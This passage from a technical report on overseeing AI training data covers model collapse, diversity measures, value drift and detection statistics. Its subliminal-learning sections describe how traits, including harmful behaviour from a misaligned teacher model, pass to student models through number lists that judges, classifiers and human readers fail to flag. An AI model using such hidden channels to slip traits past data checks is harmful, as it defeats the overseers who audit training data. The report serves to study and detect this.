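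They also proved a version of this result for linear models. If new data replaces old data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, generation i adds error in proportion to 1/i², because its output is diluted by all the earlier data, so the total stays finite.

The result concerns average error, which can miss the loss of rare content. In one of the same paper's experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces and let the data accumulate. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. Accumulation also lowers the share of every original example. After nine additions, each the size of the original dataset, the original data makes up a tenth of the pool.

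Part of the later disagreement was over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including growing average error, loss of variety and the disappearance of rare real data. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that the field still has no general definition. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse in a single sequence of models, because a developer trains only one sequence and an average over many hypothetical ones can hide what happens in it.

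By 2026, researchers broadly agreed on how synthetic data affects average performance. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) adds that stability depends on where the synthetic data comes from. In its theoretical setup, a model trained entirely on another model's output stays stable if that other model learns only from stable sources.

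Large-scale evidence covers only one round of generation. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters at Meta. Rephrased web text caused no degradation. At larger data budgets, models trained on a mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. A mixture with two thirds generated textbooks performed worse than web text alone, as theories of model collapse predict. The web text covered more distinct words than the other training sets and matched the test texts most closely, yet it did not give the best results. A developer who chooses data by average error can therefore have good reason to pick a corpus with a narrower vocabulary.

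Longer chains exist only for small models. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) ran 20 generations of models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, adding fresh human posts each time. On one set of tweets, quality and diversity barely changed when a sixteenth of the data added each time was synthetic. Losses grew as the synthetic share rose to a half, then levelled off. Among the other datasets, one Reddit collection lost much more than another, and Wikipedia text lost most at intermediate synthetic shares. But the study measured each generation on 250 texts. A kind of text that makes up 0.1 percent of the data is missing from a sample that size 78 percent of the time even when nothing has changed, so stable results in these experiments are weak evidence that rare content survived.

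The main open question is now how selecting which synthetic data to keep affects this loss. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied institutions such as hospitals that check synthetic data against their own partial records. They modelled the data as a normal distribution and let it accumulate. By their formula, without selection and with 200 draws a round, the expected variance settles at about 99 percent of its original value. With a filter that keeps only the draws closest to a fixed target, the variance falls to zero even though the original data stays in the pool, because every addition lies near the target and the original data becomes a shrinking share of the pool.

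The proof simplifies by assuming a score with a single peak, whereas real filters accept many kinds of good document. Experiments with image generators supported the same conclusion, and a shared reference built from several institutions' data reduced the loss. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) likewise finds that curating towards one objective can collapse a model that began with broad coverage, and that mixing in real data only partly restores diversity. As a remedy, it proposes curating for several preferences at once.

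Nobody yet knows how much real data is needed to preserve a chosen level of variety under such selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), which also models users' tastes drifting towards what the model produces, leaves this as an open design question. Keeping real data protects well against a general decline, but Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect some rare real content to disappear, at a rate they could not estimate.

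### Silent collapse

In *Silent Collapse* (May 2026), Zhang tested whether variety falls before performance on the usual measure does. He repeatedly trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on its own output, starting from Wikipedia text. After each generation he measured perplexity on real text and the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts. This entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few.

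| Generation | Entropy, no fixed share of real data | Perplexity | Entropy, 10% real data kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Over the first two generations, entropy fell from 3.48 to 2.64 while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0, so a developer who watched only perplexity would have seen only improvement. With 10 percent real data, perplexity ended slightly better than it began, but entropy fell by about half and then recovered only partly.

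Some fall in entropy is healthy, because a model that predicts better should also be more certain. If a model's confidence is justified, its entropy should roughly equal the natural logarithm of its perplexity on similar text. At generation 0, entropy was 3.48 and log perplexity was 3.43. At generation 2, they were 2.64 and 3.14, so the model had become more certain than its accuracy justified. This comparison assumes that the prompts resemble the test text and that Zhang measured entropy with natural logarithms, as the close match at generation 0 suggests.

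Zhang also ran five sequences of a small model on TinyStories. He dated the hidden contraction mainly from the generation in which entropy fell below half its starting value, and the visible collapse from the generation in which perplexity rose above five times its best value and stayed there. The contraction came first in all five runs, by a median of two generations. That lead depends partly on the thresholds. In the GPT-2 run without a fixed share of real data, entropy fell below half its starting value in generation 4, when perplexity had already more than doubled from its best value, so an alarm set at a doubling of perplexity would have warned a developer at least as early.

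Delay made recovery harder in the one TinyStories sequence that Zhang tested. With 0.5 percent real data and brief training, a model from generation 2 recovered to a perplexity of 64, while one from generation 8 reached only 124. With 10 percent real data and four times as much training, both recovered to about 40.

The models are small, the GPT-2 figures have no error bars, and the settings favoured collapse. For example, Zhang generated text in the TinyStories runs at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p sampling at 0.9. Next-token entropy is also an indirect sign of tail loss, since a model can become overconfident without losing any particular subject. The results give developers reason to measure variety separately from perplexity, but they do not establish how much warning developers would get with a large model.

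### Measures and their blind spots

The simplest measure is a *count by category*. A program or judge model assigns each document to a subject, dialect or source, and the overseer compares the shares. This shows exactly which of the listed categories have declined, but it can't detect the loss of anything not listed separately. If "minority languages" is one category, Welsh can replace Breton without changing the count.

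Labelling errors distort measurements of rare content more than those of common content. Suppose a kind of document makes up 0.1 percent of a batch, and the judge model finds every example but also wrongly assigns 1 percent of other documents to that kind. The measured share is then about 1.10 percent, and if the true share halves, the measured share falls only to 1.05 percent. Detecting that drop takes about 680,000 documents from each batch, compared with 47,000 for a judge that makes no errors.

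The overseer can measure a *rank-frequency slope* without deciding which kinds matter. The overseer sorts the kinds from most common to rarest and plots the logarithm of each kind's share against the logarithm of its rank. For words in ordinary text, the points lie near a straight line with a slope of about −1. Sharpening multiplies the slope by the power a, so five rounds at 1.1 would steepen it to −1.61. Truncation can shorten the line without changing its slope, so the overseer should also record where the line ends, using samples of the same size.

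*Entropy* summarises the whole distribution, but common kinds of document dominate its value. A batch with 500 documents on software, 300 on health, 190 on law and one on each of ten rare subjects has an entropy of 1.576 bits. If the rare subjects vanish and the other three even out to a third each, entropy rises to 1.585 bits, even though ten of the thirteen subjects have gone. Small samples also tend to understate entropy, because kinds missing from the sample add nothing to it.

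Measures of the average difference between texts can also miss the loss of rare content. Kovač and colleagues measured diversity with the average distance between pairs of embeddings and with self-BLEU, which scores how much wording each text shares with the others. If rare texts making up 1 percent of the data disappear, only about 2 percent of the pairs are affected.

*Coverage of a reference set* is the proportion of a fixed list of kinds, or of a fixed collection of documents, with a counterpart in the new batch. With embeddings, the overseer can draw a sphere around each new item, extending to its fifth-nearest neighbour among the new items, and count how many reference items fall inside at least one sphere. Qiao and colleagues use this measure, known as recall, for images. Because it measures only presence, a kind that has fallen from 1,000 examples to one may still count as covered.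 It also can't detect the loss of anything missing from the reference set.

The *Good-Turing estimate* uses the number of kinds seen exactly once to estimate how much a sample has missed. If N₁ kinds occur once among n documents, the probability that the next document belongs to an unseen kind is about N₁/n. This works because a kind with share p is absent from the sample and then appears in the next draw with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ, and the sum over all kinds is the expected probability of drawing an unseen kind. The expected number of kinds seen once is the sum of np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds, and dividing it by n gives almost the same total. In the example batch, the estimate is 100/1,000, or 10 percent, with a margin of roughly 2 points either way.

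The table below shows several of these measures for the same batch of 1,000 documents after different changes. The figures for copying and sharpening are expected values.

| Change | Documents on the original 100 rare subjects | Original subjects present, of 103 | Entropy (bits) | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 103 | 2.35 | 10% |
| One round of copying | 100 | 66 | 2.27 | 3.7% |
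| One round of sharpening at power 1.1, then 1,000 draws | 58 | 47 | 1.87 | 3.3% |
| 100 different rare subjects replace the old ones | 0 | 3 | 2.35 | 10% |

Copying leaves the total count of rare documents unchanged and barely moves the entropy, but the Good-Turing estimate drops by nearly two thirds. In the last row, neither entropy nor the Good-Turing estimate changes at all, even if the new "subjects" are nonsense. The models in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues did begin to produce improbable text of their own. Low coverage can't distinguish nonsense from real rare subjects either, because a healthy source with thousands of rare subjects would also supply different ones each time. Somebody has to read a sample of the documents whose subject occurs only once to tell the two apart.

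The Good-Turing estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If every distinct sentence is a kind, nearly all of them occur once and the estimate is close to 100 percent for any corpus. The overseer has to use the same categories and sample size for each batch. A team can plot several of these measures over time or combine them into one score, but it should keep the separate figures, since a rise in one can offset a fall in another in the combined score.

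### How many examples it takes

The formula used earlier for the word "goblin" also gives the cost of noticing that a rare kind has halved. With p₁ = p and p₂ = p/2, and with p small enough to ignore the terms 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂, it becomes

n = 7.84 × (p + p/2) / (p/2)² = 7.84 × 6/p ≈ 47/p

examples from each batch, for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection. The overseer would then expect to see the kind about 47 times in one batch and 23 or 24 times in the other. If the earlier share is known exactly, because a program has counted the whole reference corpus, about 26/p examples from the new batch are enough.

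Complete disappearance takes fewer examples to detect than a partial decline. If a kind of example still had its old share p, the chance of seeing none of it in n examples would be at most e^(−np). This bound falls to 5 percent when np is 3, so finding none in 3/p examples is good evidence that the share has fallen.

| Former share of the kind | Examples per batch to notice that it has halved | Examples with none seen to rule out the former share |
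|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 3 million |

A sample can contain no examples of a kind that is still in the data. If the kind's share had only halved from p, a sample of 3/p examples would still contain none 22 percent of the time. Checking many kinds also requires larger samples. An overseer who checked 10,000 unchanged kinds at the 5 percent level would expect up to 500 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent, the overseer would need to increase the sample from 3/p to about 12/p examples for each kind.

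These numbers matter mainly when a judge model or a person has to check each example. A reviewer who spends one minute on each document would need about 780 hours to read 47,000. If a program can recognise the kind of content, as with a single word, it can search the whole corpus instead.

An overseer can save work by measuring the combined share of all rare kinds of documents. Detecting a fall in that share from 10 percent of a batch to 5 percent takes only about 430 documents from each batch. This check does not identify which kinds have declined, and it misses copying that concentrates the same number of rare documents on fewer subjects. The Good-Turing estimate covers that case, but it requires assigning each document in the sample to a subject.

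*Stratified sampling* reduces the reviewer's work more when the overseer knows which rare kind to look for. A simple program sorts the whole batch into groups, called strata, and the reviewer reads extra documents from the stratum where that kind is concentrated. Suppose that 0.1 percent of a batch is written in a certain dialect, and that a list of dialect spellings picks out 2 percent of the batch, including every dialect document. The dialect then makes up 5 percent of that stratum. To notice that this share has halved, the reviewer needs about 900 documents per batch from the stratum, instead of 47,000 from the whole batch. If no dialect documents appear in the sample, 60 documents are enough to rule out the old share, instead of 3,000.

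The reduction in required documents comes from oversampling the stratum. If the reviewer instead sampled it in proportion to its size, drawing 2 percent of the sample from it, the number would fall by only about 5 percent. With oversampling, the overseer must multiply a dialect's share of the stratum by the stratum's share of the whole batch, which the sorting program can count exactly. Otherwise the overseer could miss the dialect's decline if the whole stratum shrank while its mix stayed the same.

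A poor sorting rule can undo these gains. If the spelling list finds only 80 percent of the dialect documents, the other fifth are scattered through the remaining 98 percent of the batch, where counting them takes as much work as before. Rephrasing can also replace the dialect spellings with standard ones but keep the subject and the speaker's point of view. The stratum would then shrink sharply, and the overseer would have to read documents outside it to learn whether the content had disappeared or only the spelling had changed.

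## Gradual value drift

Value drift is a change in training data that shifts the attitudes or priorities of a model trained on it. The definition refers to the trained model because the text alone can mislead readers about its effect. In the experiments below, some large changes in the opinions a dataset favoured had little effect on a model, while training on lists of random-looking numbers changed its answers a great deal.

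To measure value drift between an early batch of training data and a later one, we can train a model on each with the same recipe and ask both models the same set of questions. The drift is the share of questions on which the later model takes a given side minus the earlier model's share, provided that this difference is larger than two training runs on the same data would produce. When Liu and colleagues retrained their models with new random seeds, the standard deviation was typically between 1 and 8 percentage points, depending on the model and the training method. For the less stable models, a five-point shift between two single runs could easily be chance.

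Sometimes each opinion in the text is legitimate but the mix of opinions changes, which a reader could detect by counting the opinions in each batch. In other cases, the text contains nothing a reader could count to detect the drift.

### When the mixture of opinions moves

For their mixture experiments, Liu and colleagues used Pew Research Center survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They rewrote half of the questions in 25 ways each and attached one group's majority answer to each version. Across the eleven resulting corpora, one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. A reviewer would have little reason to reject any of these answers, since each is the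 most common one in a large part of the population.

The team trained three open base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths, all starting with supervised fine-tuning. Some paths added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives the model both groups' answers and marks one as better. Some added reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the model writes eight answers to a question and is rewarded for those that match the chosen group's answer. In the main experiment, earlier stages used a balanced mixture and only the last stage used the uneven one.

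The agreement score is the share of questions on which the model sides with the first group, leaving out answers that match neither. If a model reproduced its corpus exactly, a corpus with 60 percent Democratic answers would give a score of 60 percent. For the Llama model after fine-tuning alone, corpora with 40, 50 and 60 percent Democratic answers gave scores of 26, 51 and 72 percent. Near an even split, a ten-point change in the corpus changed the score by more than twenty points.

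The table gives the amplification for each path, averaged over three models and three pairs of groups. Amplification is how much further the agreement score is from an even split than the corpus is. "Covered" questions are those whose rewritten versions were in the training data. The last column comes from a separate test, described below, of whether further training could undo an existing preference.

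| Training path | Amplification, covered questions (points) | Amplification, other questions (points) | Biased or neutral starting models that no final mixture could balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 | 0 of 33 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | +16.5 | −6.6 | at most 6 of 33 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | +8.9 | −7.7 | at most 6 of 33 |
| Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | +4.4 | −10.3 | 17 of 33 |
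| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference training | +12.9 | −8.8 | 10 of 33 |

On questions outside the training data, the models still moved towards the group that supplied more answers, but by less than the corpus did. This effect levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70 percent of the answers. On questions the training data covered, the amplification persisted even when the team diluted the opinions with five times as many general knowledge questions.

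Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counted only each model's most probable answer. A model that had learned a 60–40 split was therefore always scored as giving the majority answer. With the full probabilities, amplification was smaller on every path but still positive. Amplification largely disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. Their agreement then rose roughly in line with the corpus, so reasoning made them follow the mixture more closely but did not make them neutral.

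A more serious problem is that the models chose numbered options. When the team reversed the order of the options in the test, the direction of the effect usually reversed too. The models had apparently learned to answer certain questions with certain numbers, at least as much as they had learned opinions. The results are good evidence that training can exaggerate a majority among answers, but weaker evidence about attitudes.

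To test whether later training can restore balance, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned eleven versions of each model on the party questions, with answers ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then continued training each version with every possible final mixture. A second round of fine-tuning always restored balance, using a mixture that was 40 to 60 percent Republican regardless of the starting point. Preference training on a balanced corpus barely changed a biased model, and balancing a strongly biased one took a clear majority of opposing answers. When preference training was combined with reinforcement learning, no mixture balanced some of the models. The effect of a batch can therefore depend on what the model has already learned.

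### Stances in free-form answers

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) avoids the problem of numbered options by letting models answer in their own words. It uses "value drift" to mean a change in the model itself during training. Its 550 questions cover 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and were selected from prompts written by people in 75 countries. At regular points in training, each model wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

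The models' stances changed most during supervised fine-tuning, and early in it. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training steps. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of generated instructions and answers, it became 15 points more supportive, and its share of neutral answers hardly changed.

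The datasets differed in the same way. Among examples related to the test questions, GPT-4o rated 72.3 percent of those in WildChat as neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca as supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach a political position. A data team that gradually replaced one with the other would change its model's stances without adding any answer that a reviewer would reject.

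Preference training on two widely used datasets had less effect, but some of the shifts were larger than the minimal to no drift that Bhatia and colleagues describe. On climate change, the share of supportive answers rose by 20 points with one training method and by 27 with another. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 13 points.

They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in style and seldom in stance. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO on pairs that favoured support raised the share of supportive answers on immigration by 53 points. PPO, another common method, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, left that share almost unchanged whichever side the pairs favoured. This explains why Liu and colleagues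 saw such strong effects from DPO, since each of their pairs also set one group's answer against the other's. An overseer of preference data should therefore measure the difference in stance between the two answers in each pair, because a count of stances over all the answers would stay the same even if someone swapped every "preferred" and "rejected" label.

### Estimating a mixture with an imperfect judge

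In a real corpus, nobody has attached a group to each opinion, so a judge model has to label the documents, and it will make mistakes. Let θ be the true share of documents that favour some position. The judge's *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of those documents that it labels correctly. Its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of all other documents that it correctly leaves unlabelled. If the judge reports a share p, the correction used earlier for machine-written web pages becomes

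θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models.

If a judge correctly labels 90 percent of the examples that have a trait (q₁) and 95 percent of those that don't (q₀), a rise in the true share from 50 to 60 percent appears as a rise from 47.5 to 56 percent, or 8.5 points instead of 10. In general, the measured change is the true change multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.85 here. A judge with constant error rates will understate drift, but it won't create drift or reverse its direction as long as it does better than guessing.

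If the judge's error rates change, the measured share can drift even when the true share does not. Text from a new generator might express the same views less directly, which could lower the judge's sensitivity to 80 percent. If the true share were still 50 percent, the measured share would be 42.5 percent. An overseer who corrected this with the old error rates would get 44 percent and conclude that support had fallen by six points. The overseer therefore has to measure the error rates again when the source or style of the data changes.

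That requires people to label some documents. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates q₁ and q₀ from such a set by comparing the judge's labels with the human ones. The variance of the corrected share is then approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of documents the judge labels, m₁ is the number of human-labelled documents that favour the position, and m₀ is the number that do not. With a true share of 50 percent, 10,000 judged documents and 100 human-labelled ones of each kind, the 95 percent margin of error is about 4.4 points either way. Letting the judge read the entire corpus would reduce it only to 4.3, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled set. With 1,000 human-labelled documents of each kind, the margin falls to 1.8 points.

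Comparing two batches takes less human labelling if the judge's error rates are the same in both. The estimated change in the true share of documents with the trait is then the change in p, the share the judge flags, divided by q₀ + q₁ − 1, where q₀ and q₁ are the judge's accuracy on documents without and with the trait. With 10,000 judged documents per batch and only 100 human-labelled documents of each kind, the estimate of a 10-point change has a margin of error of about 2 points.

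The human-labelled documents must also resemble the ones the judge will see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient test set will misstate the correction if the documents that matter most are also harder to judge. It recommends choosing the labelled documents by the same random procedure as the main sample. In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, GPT-4o's labels agreed with human judgement in 92 of 100 checked cases, but those cases were models' answers, not training examples. If the judge mislabelled 8 percent of neutral examples and 8 percent of non-neutral ones, correcting for those errors would raise WildChat's neutral share from 72 percent to about 77.

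The correction fails when a judge misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check automated customer transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects, so there was no count to correct. If a judge with a sensitivity of 20 percent finds nothing in 1,000 documents, the true share is probably below 1.5 percent, but only if that sensitivity holds for the content being checked. A judge that never detects a certain way of expressing a view would also report zero, however common that view was.

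### When the text does not show the trait

Counting opinions works only if the documents contain opinions. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on those lists. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

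The same happened with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or worked through math problems. The team also had a teacher that gave harmful answers write out solutions to math problems. They kept only the solutions with correct answers and harmless reasoning, but the student trained on them still began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Several controls address the possibility that the data contained hints of the trait. A program rejected any reply that was not a plain list of numbers in a strict format. When the teacher was harmful, the team also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. For comparison, they trained other students on numbers from a model without the owl instruction. Judge models could not reliably identify the trait in the data, and neither could a model given many of the examples in its prompt. The team also read many examples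 and found no sign of the trait.

The strongest control was changing the student model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a readable reference to owls, any capable model should have been able to learn from it. Transfer also occurred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the team thinks were trained from the same starting point. The version published in Nature in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, says the effect requires the same base model or one with matching behaviour.

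Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. In simplified form, suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and training then changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The dot product of that step with d is η|Jd|², which is never negative, so the step cannot lead away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers and the change concerned owls. The argument does not hold if the two models start from different parameters, and the theorem does not predict how much of a trait a student will learn over thousands of steps.

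Transfer does not always require a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects. Liu and colleagues had their opinion-trained Llama models answer reasoning, general knowledge and mathematics questions, then used the answers to train smaller models, including some from other families. Pairs of teachers with opposite leanings differed by 63 points in agreement on covered questions, and their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points. Some of the training data contained a visible sign of a problem. On one set of two-option questions, teachers answered "1" between 13 and 95 percent of the time, although "1" was correct 51 percent of the time. Counting the answers would have revealed that something was wrong, but not that it involved religion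 or politics.

### How general the effect is

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the basic result and found that its strength varies widely. After training on number lists from a teacher model that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen model named him as its favourite politician in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. Gemma showed a smaller effect overall, and Ministral showed almost none. For three of the ten animals, Qwen became less likely to name the animal its teacher favoured.

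The team also trained a simple classifier to tell number lists written by a panda-loving teacher from control lists. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random list from the panda-loving teacher higher than a random control list, was 0.53, while guessing gives 0.50. The team concluded that the two datasets could not be meaningfully separated.

That is clearly right for single lists, but an overseer can detect smaller differences by comparing whole datasets. If the classifier's scores follow a bell curve in both datasets, an AUC of 0.53 means the averages differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate would take about 1,400 lists from each dataset, and each student's training set contained 10,000. This assumes that the AUC of 0.53 isn't due to chance, which is harder to rule out if the classifier was tested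 on few lists. The overseer would also need clean lists from the same model for comparison, and would learn only that the two datasets differ, not that one of them would teach a student to love pandas.

The main dispute is over how the student is trained. Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition limits how complex it can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that transfer rose with rank up to a point and then fell. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights.

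The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under that prompt but in 0.9 percent under Qwen's default prompt. A tester who didn't use the training prompt would have found nothing wrong with this model.

The evidence supports the claim that whether a student shows the trait depends heavily on the prompt and on which of the student's parameters can change, but not the broader claim that the whole effect is an artefact of LoRA. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that the most consistent results came through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports a stronger effect when training used no LoRA and changed only the student's embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into numbers. With this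 method, even Llama models, which had shown very little change before, picked up their teachers' preferences.

Two further papers suggest that the data can carry a trait even when the student does not show it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studied teachers whose trait came from a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations. The students always learned something close to the teacher's vector, even when their answers did not change, so checking a model's internal state might reveal a trait that is not visible in its answers. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually take tens of thousands of examples, which is consistent with each example carrying a very weak signal.

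The traits in these experiments are mostly simple. According to Nature Asia, the original team says that favourite animals and trees are simplistic and that more research is needed on how models might learn complex traits this way. Nobody has yet shown how often subliminal learning changes the values of commercial models in ordinary training.

### Finding the prompt that explains a dataset

If a trait is spread over thousands of examples, a method that considers them together may be able to find it. SALVE, the method introduced in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looks for the instruction that would make a model most likely to produce the whole dataset. For each question x with answer y, it asks how probable y is under a candidate system prompt s, and it tries to minimise the average loss

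L(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s).

If the teacher wrote the answers under a prompt s*, this loss on average equals a constant plus a measure of how far the answers expected under s differ from those expected under s*. The measure is zero when s = s* and positive for any prompt that would lead to different answers, so with enough data, no other prompt can have a lower loss than s*. Finding s* this way is difficult because nobody can try every possible prompt.

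SALVE therefore begins with a "soft prompt", a block of 128 embeddings that need not correspond to any words. Ordinary training adjusts the embeddings, while the model stays fixed, until the model predicts the dataset well. SALVE then replaces the system prompt with the soft prompt and asks the model to repeat its instructions. The replies are often generic or confused, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of twelve rounds, it generates 64 continuations, tests each on 256 training examples, and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

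The test data were number lists from Qwen teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. An earlier method that also asks the model to put a soft prompt into words succeeded in 17. Seven other prompt-search methods never named the animal, though several found gibberish strings that lowered the loss.

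The average loss was 0.516 under Qwen's default prompt, 0.437 under the prompts that SALVE found and 0.410 under the teachers' own prompts. Changing the prompt made the lists considerably easier to predict, although a simple classifier had found almost nothing in similar data. SALVE also recovered the trait from datasets that had not changed a student. Selection among ordinary preference data, described earlier, can pass traits even to a student from another model family.

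SALVE is attractive to an overseer because it does not require a guess about what to look for. But in these tests, every dataset with a trait was built to have one, usually with a single prompt. A slowly drifting corpus has many sources, and one short prompt may describe only its most obvious feature, such as its format or subject. SALVE recovered traits from number lists mixed with unrelated data, but the study does not establish how small a share of a large corpus the method could detect. The recovered text can also include things the model made up. For example, one prompt recovered from data selected for flattery contained a warning about carbohydrates.

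### Hard cases for the definition

Value drift does not imply that anything has gone wrong. If earlier batches have left a model leaning to one side and a team adds data to bring it back to the middle, that is value drift by the definition, because the model's attitudes move. The mixture in a batch is a poor guide by itself to how the batch will change the model. In the preference training by Liu and colleagues, a balanced batch did little to correct a biased model, and the batch that did correct it leaned clearly the other way, so an overseer who looked only at the counts would have preferred the balanced batch.

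Such a correction may also be fragile. When the team fine-tuned their Qwen models on 40 opposing examples, models whose first preference had survived later training switched sides on 20 percent of the answers that had favoured their preferred group, compared with 55 percent for models whose first preference later training had changed. Two models with the same attitudes today can therefore respond very differently to the next small batch of examples.

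A change in public opinion is harder to judge, because whether the model has drifted depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that support for one party's positions rises from 40 to 50 percent of the public and the corpus follows exactly. The corpus is as representative as before, but a model trained on it will have moved, perhaps further than the public did. In the fine-tuned Llama model described above, the same ten-point change in the data raised agreement from 26 to 51 percent. Conversely, a developer who kept using the Pew surveys behind that experiment, which date from 2017 to 2021, would see no drift from batch to batch while the public's views moved away from the model's.

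A deliberate policy change also fits the definition of value drift. For example, a developer might decide that its model should stop taking sides on abortion, then replace one-sided answers with neutral ones over ten batches. As with intended filtering, only a record of the decision distinguishes this from an unwanted change.

A written policy also allows a more precise check, because it specifies which attitudes should change. If the model becomes neutral on abortion as planned but also more supportive of immigration, the second change is a side effect that nobody approved. Measuring the data cannot show whether the first change was a good idea, because that depends on whether the policy itself is good.

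## Comparing a batch with a reference corpus

Most of the sample sizes given so far apply when the overseer already knows what to count, such as one word or one rare subject. An overseer who doesn't know what may have changed can instead use a *two-sample test* to check whether a whole batch differs from a *reference corpus*, a set of earlier or trusted data.

### How a two-sample test works

The test starts with a *null hypothesis*, that the documents in the batch and the reference come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, divide the rest into four steps. The overseer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, usually 5 percent, and computes a *statistic*, a number that tends to be larger the more the two sets differ. The overseer then calculates the *p-value*, the probability of a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis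 is true, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below the chosen rate.

A *permutation test* gives the p-value with few assumptions about the data. If both sets come from the same distribution, the labels "batch" and "reference" are arbitrary, so the overseer can pool the documents, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and compute the statistic again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the statistic gets by chance.

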